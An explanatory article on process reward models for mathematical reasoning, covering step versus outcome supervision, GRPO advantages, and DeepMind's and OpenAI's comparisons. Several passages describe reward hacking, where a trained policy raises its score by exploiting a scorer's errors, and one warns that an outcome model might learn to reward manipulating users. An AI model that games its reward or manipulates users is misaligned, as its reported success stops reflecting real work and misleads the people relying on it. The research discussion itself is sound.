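# Process reward models, from step-level supervision to reported abandonment

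## What it means to reward answers or to reward steps

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. The usual alternative is to score only the final answer. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Results between 2022 and 2024 were good. For example, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), used a PRM to solve 78% of a sample of competition problems. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and listed PRMs among the things that had not worked. The same entry appears in the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

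The two companies used PRMs for different jobs, which partly explains why DeepSeek reported dropping the method despite results like that. OpenAI's model chose among finished solutions, while DeepSeek wanted a signal to train on. Seeing how much that difference matters requires some definitions.

### Reasoning in text, and learning from reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large enough model will write such text if the prompt contains a few worked examples. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on one set of school word problems rose from 16% to 47% when the technique was first used. But a year earlier, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving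 With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had found that the models of the time did worse on harder problems when they wrote out steps first.

Three sets of problems come up again and again in this literature:

- GSM8K, the set behind the 16% and 47%, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. It comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
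- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest whose problems sit at level 5 on that scale. DeepSeek used it as the main validation set for R1.

In all three a program can check the final answer, which turns out to matter a great deal.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever picks the next action, which here is the language model being trained. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each reasoning step as one action, so the policy takes in the problem and the steps so far and writes the next step. A reward is a number assigned to what the policy has written. In each round of training, the policy writes solutions, a program or another model scores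 them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring solutions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This doesn't require a reference solution for the model to imitate.

### Scoring the answer, scoring the steps

Lightman and colleagues showed their human labellers this problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A correct solution starts with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 14 and arrives at 14. Two hypothetical solvers, Bea and Carl, make mistakes. Bea expands the bracket wrongly, to 5x = 6x − 7, and gets 7. Carl makes two sign errors. He writes 5x = 6x + 14, then concludes that x = 14, although his equation gives −14.

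Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only. It passes the correct solution, fails Bea's and passes Carl's. If a rule or program does the checking rather than a learned scorer, the result is a verifiable reward. For MATH, the program compares the boxed answer at the end of the solution with the stored answer, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. For code, the program runs unit tests, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward as the fraction of tests passed. Such a reward offers a policy little to exploit if the tests are complete, but it still gives Carl's solution full marks because it checks only the final result.

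An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on solutions to problems with known answers, using only whether each final answer was right. It can then estimate how likely a solution to a new problem is to be right, whereas a program that checks answers needs a stored answer to compare against.

Process supervision is feedback on each step. A labeller going through Bea's solution would approve the first two lines and mark the third as wrong. A PRM learns from labels like these. In the notation of *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), slightly simplified, a solution to problem x has steps y₁ to y_T, and the PRM gives for each step t the probability

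$$r_t = P(c_t = 1 \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t),$$

where c_t = 1 means that step t is correct.

It is not obvious how to label the steps after the first error. Bea's last line, x = 7, follows from the false equation above it, so it is unclear whether to call it a correct step. Uesato and colleagues labelled everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, whereas Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at that point. Someone also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues simplified this by first training their model to put each step on its own line. Under the general definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a PRM divides a solution into segments, in any way, and attaches a reward to each. An ORM is then the trivial case with a single segment.

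### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

There is another quantity that people attach to steps, and it is easy to confuse with correctness. The value of a partial solution is the probability that a given policy, carrying on from there, reaches the right answer:

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t, \text{ with } \pi \text{ writing the rest}).$$

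Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing PRMs from value models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They say a PRM judges whether the current step is right, while a value model predicts what will happen later.

A step's value depends on the policy that continues the solution, but its correctness does not. After 5x = 2(3x − 7), every step so far is correct, but the value might be only 0.6 for a weak policy that often botches the expansion, compared with 0.99 for a strong one. After Bea's wrong line, 5x = 6x − 7, the value can still be above zero, because a policy that substitutes its answer back into the problem may find the mistake and finish with 14.

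Early work already mixed judging a step's correctness with predicting whether the solution would succeed. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, which included any step that made the right solution unreachable "without undoing that step", so annotators were partly judging what could still follow. An outcome reward model (ORM) applied halfway through a solution also makes a forecast, since its training labels record only how each solution ended. Cobbe and colleagues describe theirs, which gives a prediction after every token, as a value function. Value is also attractive in practice because a program can estimate it without human annotators, by having the policy finish the same partial solution many times and counting the right answers.

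### Choosing a solution and training a policy

A scorer has two uses. It can pick among solutions that the policy has already written, or it can supply the reward in training.

The simplest way to pick an answer is best-of-N, which has the policy write N complete solutions and picks the one the scorer rates highest. Majority voting uses no scorer and takes the most common final answer. It is a surprisingly strong baseline, and a scorer that cannot beat it is not worth using. The two methods can be combined by weighting each solution's vote by its score. A PRM can also score a solution before it is finished. In the beam search that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the policy writes many candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the policy writes several continuations of each of the best few. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

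None of this changes the policy. In training, the scores drive updates to the policy's parameters, so the next batch of solutions comes from a policy that has already moved towards whatever scored well. That makes reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better, a much bigger worry. Every learned scorer overrates some inputs. A fixed policy produces them now and then, but training makes the policy produce them more and more often.

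Using a scorer only to pick among sampled solutions can also exploit its errors. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with one of their verifiers rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Snell and colleagues found that search against a PRM produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content. Still, a search over a few hundred samples can do only limited damage, and an experimenter who sees accuracy fall can sample fewer solutions. A policy trained for thousands of updates against a faulty scorer is harder to repair.

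OpenAI's 78% is strong evidence that a PRM can choose well among solutions, but it leaves open whether PRMs work well for training. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not train their solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking.

### From step scores to a solution score

Ranking whole solutions requires one number for each, and a PRM gives one per step. Suppose a three-step solution gets 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9. There are three common ways to combine them:

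| Method | Calculation | Solution score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.342 |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.4 |
| Last | score of the final step | 0.9 |

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. A rival solution that gets 0.8 on each of its three steps wins by product (0.512) or minimum (0.8) but loses by last score (0.8).

The right way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, then a step scored 0.4 is probably wrong, and later steps should not make up for it. The product of the scores then estimates the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their solution score. They acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60, less than the 0.61 from three shakier steps at 0.85. The choice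 made little difference in their tests, where 78.2% of problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

If the scores are values, the same three numbers describe a solution that started well, ran into trouble and recovered. The final 0.9 already reflects the trouble, so multiplying it by the earlier forecasts counts the same evidence more than once. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and support it with experiments. Last-step scoring worked best for PRMs whose labels came from sampled completions, while product and minimum worked better for PRMs whose labels came from human or model judges. Snell and colleagues also found the last score best for a PRM that learned from sampled completions. A paper that reports a best-of-N result without naming its scoring method therefore omits important information.

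### One advantage for every token

The training method behind DeepSeek's R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model alongside the policy to predict, from each partial solution, the reward still to come. That value model is typically about as large as the policy, and DeepSeek argues that its job becomes very hard with long chains of thought, where the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO does away with it. For each problem the policy writes a group of solutions, each gets a reward r_i, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

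$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of solutions in the group, and A_i is the advantage of solution i, meaning how much better it did than the policy's typical attempt at that problem. Each update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model keep training stable.

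If one of four solutions is right, and the verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantage is larger when right solutions are rarer, so one right solution in sixteen would get about 3.87. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, the advantages are all zero, and the policy learns nothing about solving that problem.

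Every token of a solution gets the same advantage. If Carl's is the only solution that reaches 14, the update reinforces both of his sign errors. Bea's two good lines get −0.58, the same as her bad one. Deciding which parts of a solution deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment. An outcome reward can't do this within a single solution, but good steps turn up more often in solutions that succeed, so over enough samples the undeserved reward and blame should largely cancel. This can be slow on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one more of them wrong adds little information.

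A PRM is meant to identify the step where a solution goes wrong. The drawback, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is that it replaces a reliable check that gives no information about individual steps with a learned scorer that may be biased, badly calibrated or open to hacking. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the step scores are and how many samples a developer could generate instead.

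## 2021–2022: the first verifiers and the first comparison

In 2021, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got most GSM8K problems wrong even after fine-tuning on that dataset. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated the trend across model sizes, naively by their own account, and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They instead had one model write many solutions and trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to pick the best.

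### Learning to check from answers alone

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned the solution-writing model on the GSM8K training problems, stopping after two passes because longer training made its solutions too alike. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They trained the verifier, an outcome reward model (ORM), for one pass on these marked solutions, with a prediction after every token. A version that predicted only at the end learned faster at first but soon overfitted, though dropout, a standard remedy, closed most of the gap. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting at every token made the verifier more likely to judge the reasoning along the way and not just memorise answers.

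On new problems, OpenAI used best-of-N with 100 solutions, which let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. The gain was roughly the same as from making the model thirty times larger. OpenAI announced that its system scored 55% on problems where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, and writing 100 solutions with the small model takes more computation than writing one with the large model.

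It was unclear what the verifier based its scores on. A small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model worked much better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues thought the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues. But in one of their hand-picked examples, it gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, although such a solution would have been labeled correct in its training data.

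In June 2022, Li, Lin and colleagues made an early attempt at step labels without human annotation in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. In each solution with a wrong answer, they found the first step with no equivalent in any solution that reached the right answer, and labeled that step and everything after it negative. Their system solved 83.2% of GSM8K, a record at the time, but the step labels contributed little. Two weaker models gained 0.3 and 1.3 points from them, and the strongest lost 0.8.

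### How DeepMind set up the comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in November 2022. They used a 70-billion-parameter base model and GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and reported two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, trace error is the share with at least one wrong step. Bea's wrong answer to the fraction problem would therefore count only towards final-answer error, while Carl's solution, with its two sign errors, would count only towards trace error.

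In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right total for two days, 12. A program that checks final answers can filter out wrong ones, but it would pass this solution on to a student. The researchers cared most about the errors that such a check misses, partly for safety reasons.

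The study's policies started in one of two ways. Some were trained to imitate the written solutions that come with GSM8K, which the study treats as process supervision because the policy learns from every line. Others were given only five worked examples in a prompt and then trained on final answers. The written solutions provide hundreds of tokens of supervision per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer.

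The ORM was trained on 96 solutions per problem. For the process reward model (PRM), human annotators read three solutions per problem and marked the first major mistake in each. To avoid spending effort on easy problems, they saw only those that the imitating policy had got wrong by majority vote. After cleaning, the dataset contained 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. Because this dataset was small, the PRM started from the ORM's parameters. The PRM was therefore an ORM with some extra training on steps, which makes any difference between the two harder to interpret.

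At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. A majority vote decided the final answer when there was no reward model. When there was one, each solution's vote was weighted by its reward model score, and the reasoning came from the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

For reinforcement learning they used expert iteration, in which the policy writes many candidates, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the policy trains to imitate those. They ran up to five rounds with three selection rules:

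- The final-answer rule kept complete solutions that reached the right answer.
- The ORM rule kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
- The PRM rule worked one step at a time. The policy proposed 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and carried on from there.

### Similar scores, different reasoning

The ranges in the table come from disagreement between raters. A solution counts as flawed in the lower figure only if both raters found a mistake, and in the upper figure if either did.

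| How the policy learned | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then final-answer rule | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompt, then final-answer rule | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
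| Written solutions, then final-answer rule | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Prompt, then ORM rule | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions, then ORM rule | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions, then PRM rule | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, learning from answers alone gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating full solutions (23.5% against 22.3%) but much higher trace error (19.8% against 11.4%). Reranking with either an ORM or a PRM reduced both kinds of error by similar amounts. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of about nine test problems.

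Uesato and colleagues' results show that final-answer rewards did little measurable harm to the reasoning of a policy that had first imitated people's written solutions, but didn't teach sound reasoning to a policy that started from a prompt. Training the first kind of policy on final answers moved its trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a significant change. With ORM reranking, the trace error after this training was 3.7%. The best figure for policies that started from a prompt was 12.4%. The paper states that 12.4% was the best trace error of any model trained directly on final answers, but its own table contradicts this.

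The best overall figures, 12.7% and 3.4%, came from the ORM rule. The PRM rule, an early trial of a PRM as a training signal, did about as well when the policy wrote 96 solutions. When the policy wrote only its most probable solution, final-answer error was 31.2% after training with the ORM rule, 34.4% with the PRM rule and 35.0% with the final-answer rule. The PRM's weak result may be partly due to the selection procedure. In separate tests, choosing among candidates at every step did slightly worse than choosing among whole solutions, often because all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake.

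Reward model scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the imitating policy with PRM reranking skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### An outcome model that tracks steps

Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with both sets of labels, which helped explain why the two reward models had similar results. Averaged over all steps, the predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with labels for whether the final answer was right, the kind the ORM was trained on. The researchers suggest that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's.

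Part of the gap is expected. Every line of Bea's solution has the outcome label "incorrect", including the two good lines before her slip. Those lines give no sign that she will go wrong, so a sensible forecast at that point is that she will reach the right answer, which matches the step label. Comparing predictions only at the last step removes this effect, because the two labels differ there only for solutions like Carl's, with a right answer and a wrong step. The ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels.

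Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold in other domains. Wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers, so a model can better predict whether an answer is right by detecting wrong steps. If the outcome is a user's reported satisfaction, manipulating the user might raise it, and an outcome model would learn to score manipulation highly.

Later work found that the effect extends to harder mathematics but is weaker than it appears from the 85% figure. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) repeats the comparison on MATH and again finds that the ORM agrees more with a PRM than with final-answer labels. But on a balanced set of human step labels, where guessing would score 50%, its ORM scored 64.3% and its PRM 80.4%.

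Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, explain why the effect varies. An ORM estimates value for the policy that wrote its training data. If that policy nearly always fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the first step, when no mistake has been made. Value is a good indicator of correctness only when the policy usually succeeds from a sound start and seldom recovers from a bad one. They measured 73% accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter ORM on GSM8K and 85% on an easier set of word problems, using step labels they generated by sampling completions.

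### What counted as a major mistake

Trace error and the PRM's labels both depend on what annotators considered wrong. For the training labels, a step was a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect" or if the solver would have to undo the step to reach the correct solution. A step could meet one criterion without meeting the other.

Their examples include a problem about a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. One solution with the right final answer states that the boat took in 2/10 = 0.2 litres for every 10 feet. That is actually the amount per foot, and a rater marked the line as the first mistake. But the next steps need the number 0.2, so the mistake doesn't keep the solution from reaching the right answer. In another problem, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 north and 110 south, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The model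 writes that the bird travels 446 miles between them. That is the length of the route, but the homes are 374 miles apart, and the solution can't reach that answer without abandoning the 446 figure.

An annotator can often tell whether a line is false by reading it, but judging whether it makes a correct solution unreachable requires considering every way to continue. This judgement concerns whether any solver could still succeed, whereas value measures how often one policy does. It was easy enough on GSM8K, because the problems are short and annotators had a reference solution, but would be much more demanding on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues later used separate labels for steps that are merely correct and steps that also make progress.

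### How much the numbers can bear

Annotators found it harder to agree about solutions with right answers, which are the ones trace error depends on. Two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When nearly every solution is sound, raters who approve almost everything will agree most of the time. Li and colleagues had found no wrong steps in the right-answer solutions their annotators checked, but these came only from problems that all three of the compared solutions got right, which were probably easier.

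Uesato and colleagues rated 200 solutions per model, so the difference in trace error between the PRM (3.5%) and the ORM (4.4%) amounts to about two solutions, too few to show that human step labels improved on the ORM. There is stronger evidence that policies trained to imitate written solutions made fewer trace errors than policies trained only on answers. With ORM reranking, the answer-trained policy's trace error was about three times as high, both when an error counted only if both raters objected (2.1% against 0.6%) and when one objection was enough (22.8% against 8.3%).

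Supervising the steps made the reasoning sounder but hardly changed the score, and most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating written solutions, not from the PRM. The score may have changed so little because 1,560 annotated solutions were too few. That question remained open until the following year, when Lightman and colleagues used about eighty times as many step labels on harder problems and found a clear advantage for the PRM.

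## 2023: OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems, taken from MATH. They started from the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. From the resulting model they fine-tuned an ORM, a PRM and the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, compared with the 9,856 step labels DeepMind had used.

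### How people labelled the steps

The labellers needed to understand competition mathematics. Lightman (2023), in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, described recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay. Each candidate first labelled 30 screening questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed more such questions into every later round and removed labellers whose performance dropped too far.

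Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They had three labels to choose from:

- Positive meant that the step was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward.
- Neutral meant that the step was correct and reasonable, with only easily checked computations, but made no progress.
- Negative covered everything else.

Lightman and colleagues also describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The label let them postpone deciding how to treat such steps. In the end they counted neutral as positive, so the PRM scored whether a step was acceptable rather than whether it helped. They solved 78.2% of the test problems this way, against 77.4% when they counted neutral as negative.

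One solution in PRM800K is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked the first two lines, which restate the task and propose factoring both numbers, as neutral. The third line incorrectly gives 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeller marked that line negative and left the remaining 13 lines unlabelled.

Stopping at the first wrong step simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. Stopping early also limited the labeling work, because checking a solution without an answer key already means looking for its first mistake, and recording the location adds little effort.

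OpenAI settled on this format after trying another. In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidate versions of each step, could write their own if all the candidates were bad, and then continued from a good one. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible remarks that made no progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance.

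### Choosing solutions that fool the scorer

Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to label, which the current PRM scored highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, unless the answer check itself had failed. A random sample would have contained many solutions with obvious errors, and labeling those does little to improve a PRM.

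The second phase ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model generated many solutions per problem, the latest PRM ranked them, and labellers labelled the highest-ranked wrong ones. The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the labels so far. This is a form of active learning, in which the current model's output helps determine what people label next.

The method produced a dataset in which only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly. Even so, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one. OpenAI released all 1,085,590 labels it had collected on 101,599 solutions, including labels it had left out of training. Other groups later used PRM800K to train and test their own PRMs.

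### The main result

MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. To reduce overfitting, OpenAI moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set, leaving 500 chosen at random for testing. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of those 500.

Best-of-N with the PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 problems, against 72.4% with the ORM and 69.6% with majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every value of N, and its lead widened as N grew. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution to a hard problem, but it also contains more wrong solutions that look right, so a scorer that is easily fooled benefits less from it. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the PRM's accuracy held up as N increased, but the ORM's fell slightly, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with one of their verifiers.

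The PRM identified a correct solution to one trigonometry problem that the model solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. It also missed some kinds of errors, particularly in counting. It missed one in a problem where Alice and Bob exchange coloured balls. The solution counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one for each colour, but there are ten because Bob can return either of two balls of that colour.

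A program graded each chosen solution by its final answer alone. Lightman and colleagues did not measure trace error, so the 78.2% may include solutions like Carl's.

Some MATH problems had probably also appeared in GPT-4's training data, since people discuss them online, but outsiders had no way to check. In AI Now Institute's *OpenAI is pursuing a new way to fight A.I. hallucinations*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, welcomed the research but criticised OpenAI for withholding basic details about the training data. As a partial check, Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and AMC mathematics contests, all published after OpenAI had compiled the data. Each method had 100 solutions per question.

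| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting in all three AP subjects and beat it overall only because of the AMC contests. On those contests, which are the closest match to MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by only about three questions.

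### A fairer test with small models

The 5.8-point gap on MATH doesn't show how much step labels helped, because the two reward models were trained on very different data. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, or roughly 1.2 million in all. The PRM was trained on 75,000, most of them selected because an earlier version had mistakenly scored them highly. Training the ORM on PRM800K would not have made the comparison fair either, since most of the solutions in that dataset are wrong. Adding random solutions to balance the dataset did not improve the ORM. Some of the ORM's training labels were also wrong, because of solutions like Carl's.

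Human labels were too expensive for a set of controlled experiments, so Lightman and colleagues used their finished PRM as the labeller. They took models pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4, sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large PRM labelled each step, stopping at the first one it considered more than 20% likely to be negative.
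- The large PRM gave the whole solution one label, which was "correct" only if no step crossed that threshold.
- A program gave the whole solution one label by checking the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on each kind of label and compared them by best-of-500. Step labels from the large PRM gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the same PRM were noticeably better than answer checks, which they attribute to the PRM catching faulty reasoning behind right answers. Both sets of PRM labels covered the same solutions, and the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. This comparison is better evidence for process supervision than the headline result, because here only the form of the feedback differs.

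It is debatable which kind of whole-solution label makes the fairer baseline. Lightman and colleagues preferred the PRM's labels, arguing that MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, but they invited readers to decide for themselves.

In the July talk, Lightman suggested that "a lot more data" might close the rest of the gap. If so, the case for step labels depends mostly on what the labels take to produce. On MATH, outcome labels take only computation, while step labels take the time of PhD students. The experiment stopped at 200 solutions per problem, so it could not show whether more data would close the gap.

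Lightman and colleagues used the same arrangement to measure the benefit of active learning. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then built new training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer ones the small PRM found most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. From the slopes of the trend lines, they estimated that a label on a solution selected this way was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random one. The largest of these training sets did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because it used a fifth of the pool and so lacked variety.

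The 2.6-fold figure comes from a single round of selection, but OpenAI collected most of PRM800K over ten rounds, retraining the PRM each time. When the researchers tried retraining between rounds with the small models, the process was unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better. It is therefore unclear how much better the ten rounds were than random sampling.

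### Why DeepMind had found no clear gap

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found almost the same final-answer error with either kind of reward model. OpenAI's study used harder problems, a stronger base model and more labels. Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains most of the discrepancy. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had trained its PRM on far fewer labelled solutions than its ORM.

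The stronger base model seems less important, since process supervision also outperformed outcome supervision with much smaller models. But those models learned from labels supplied by a PRM based on GPT-4, so the experiment still relied on a strong model.

The effect of harder problems is unclear. Outcome labels carry less information when nearly every solution is wrong, which would favour step labels on MATH, but the PRM beat the ORM at all five difficulty levels, including the easiest. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of the number of step labels would require a large set of step labels for GSM8K, the grade-school problems DeepMind used, and OpenAI did not collect one.

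### The solution-writing model never trained on the scores

OpenAI used its reward models only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, so the evidence is about how well they select. Lightman and colleagues call training that model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" but say they intentionally left it out to focus on making the reward models reliable.

The models trained on the step labels were reward models, which do not write solutions. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because OpenAI describes training a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and states that the method "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought". Its claim of a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, rests on the same best-of-N results.

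Lightman was clearer in the July talk, saying that OpenAI had used the labels only to train models that rate solutions. How to train a model to write better solutions was still an open question. Lightman found it puzzling that GPT-4 could learn to recognise wrong steps but kept writing them.

Reinforcement learning would also have been a harder test of the PRM, because the policy could have learned to repeat mistakes that the PRM missed, like the one with the coloured balls. OpenAI's experiments did not measure how quickly that would happen or how much damage it would do.

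### Speculation about Q\* and o1

In an early reaction, Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) doubted that the method would do much on its own about wrong answers in everyday use. In comments collected in EPIC's *CNBC: OpenAI is pursuing a new way to fight A.I. 'hallucinations'* (2023), he added that it mattered whether OpenAI planned to build the findings into its products.

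In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project, Q\*, that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\*, hypothesis*, guessed that Q\* used a PRM to score branching trees of reasoning steps and then trained a model on the results, with AI systems replacing people as labellers. Lambert also noted that plenty of research existed on PRMs but very little on using them in reinforcement learning. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* connected the rumours to the same OpenAI paper and identified reliance on hired labellers as an obstacle to training at scale.

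OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 94.8% of MATH, far more than GPT-4 had managed with 1,860 attempts per problem and a PRM. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with majority voting over 64 answers, and 93% when "a learned scoring function" reranked 1,000 answers.

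OpenAI did not disclose whether that scoring function rates steps or whole solutions, or what rewards it used in training. It ruled out training "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. That restriction would still allow rewards for mathematically correct steps.

Many observers suspected that o1 relied on process supervision. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, proposed that o1 was a single model that both wrote solutions and acted as a PRM, and that it had received step rewards in training and rated several candidate steps as it answered. Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* listed four "suspects": process rewards, training on successful samples, tree search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and learning to correct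 mistakes. They noted that step-by-step guidance was known to work, but doubted that it was enough to produce planning. According to *o1 a technical primer*, Rush considered some form of process rewards the most likely explanation.

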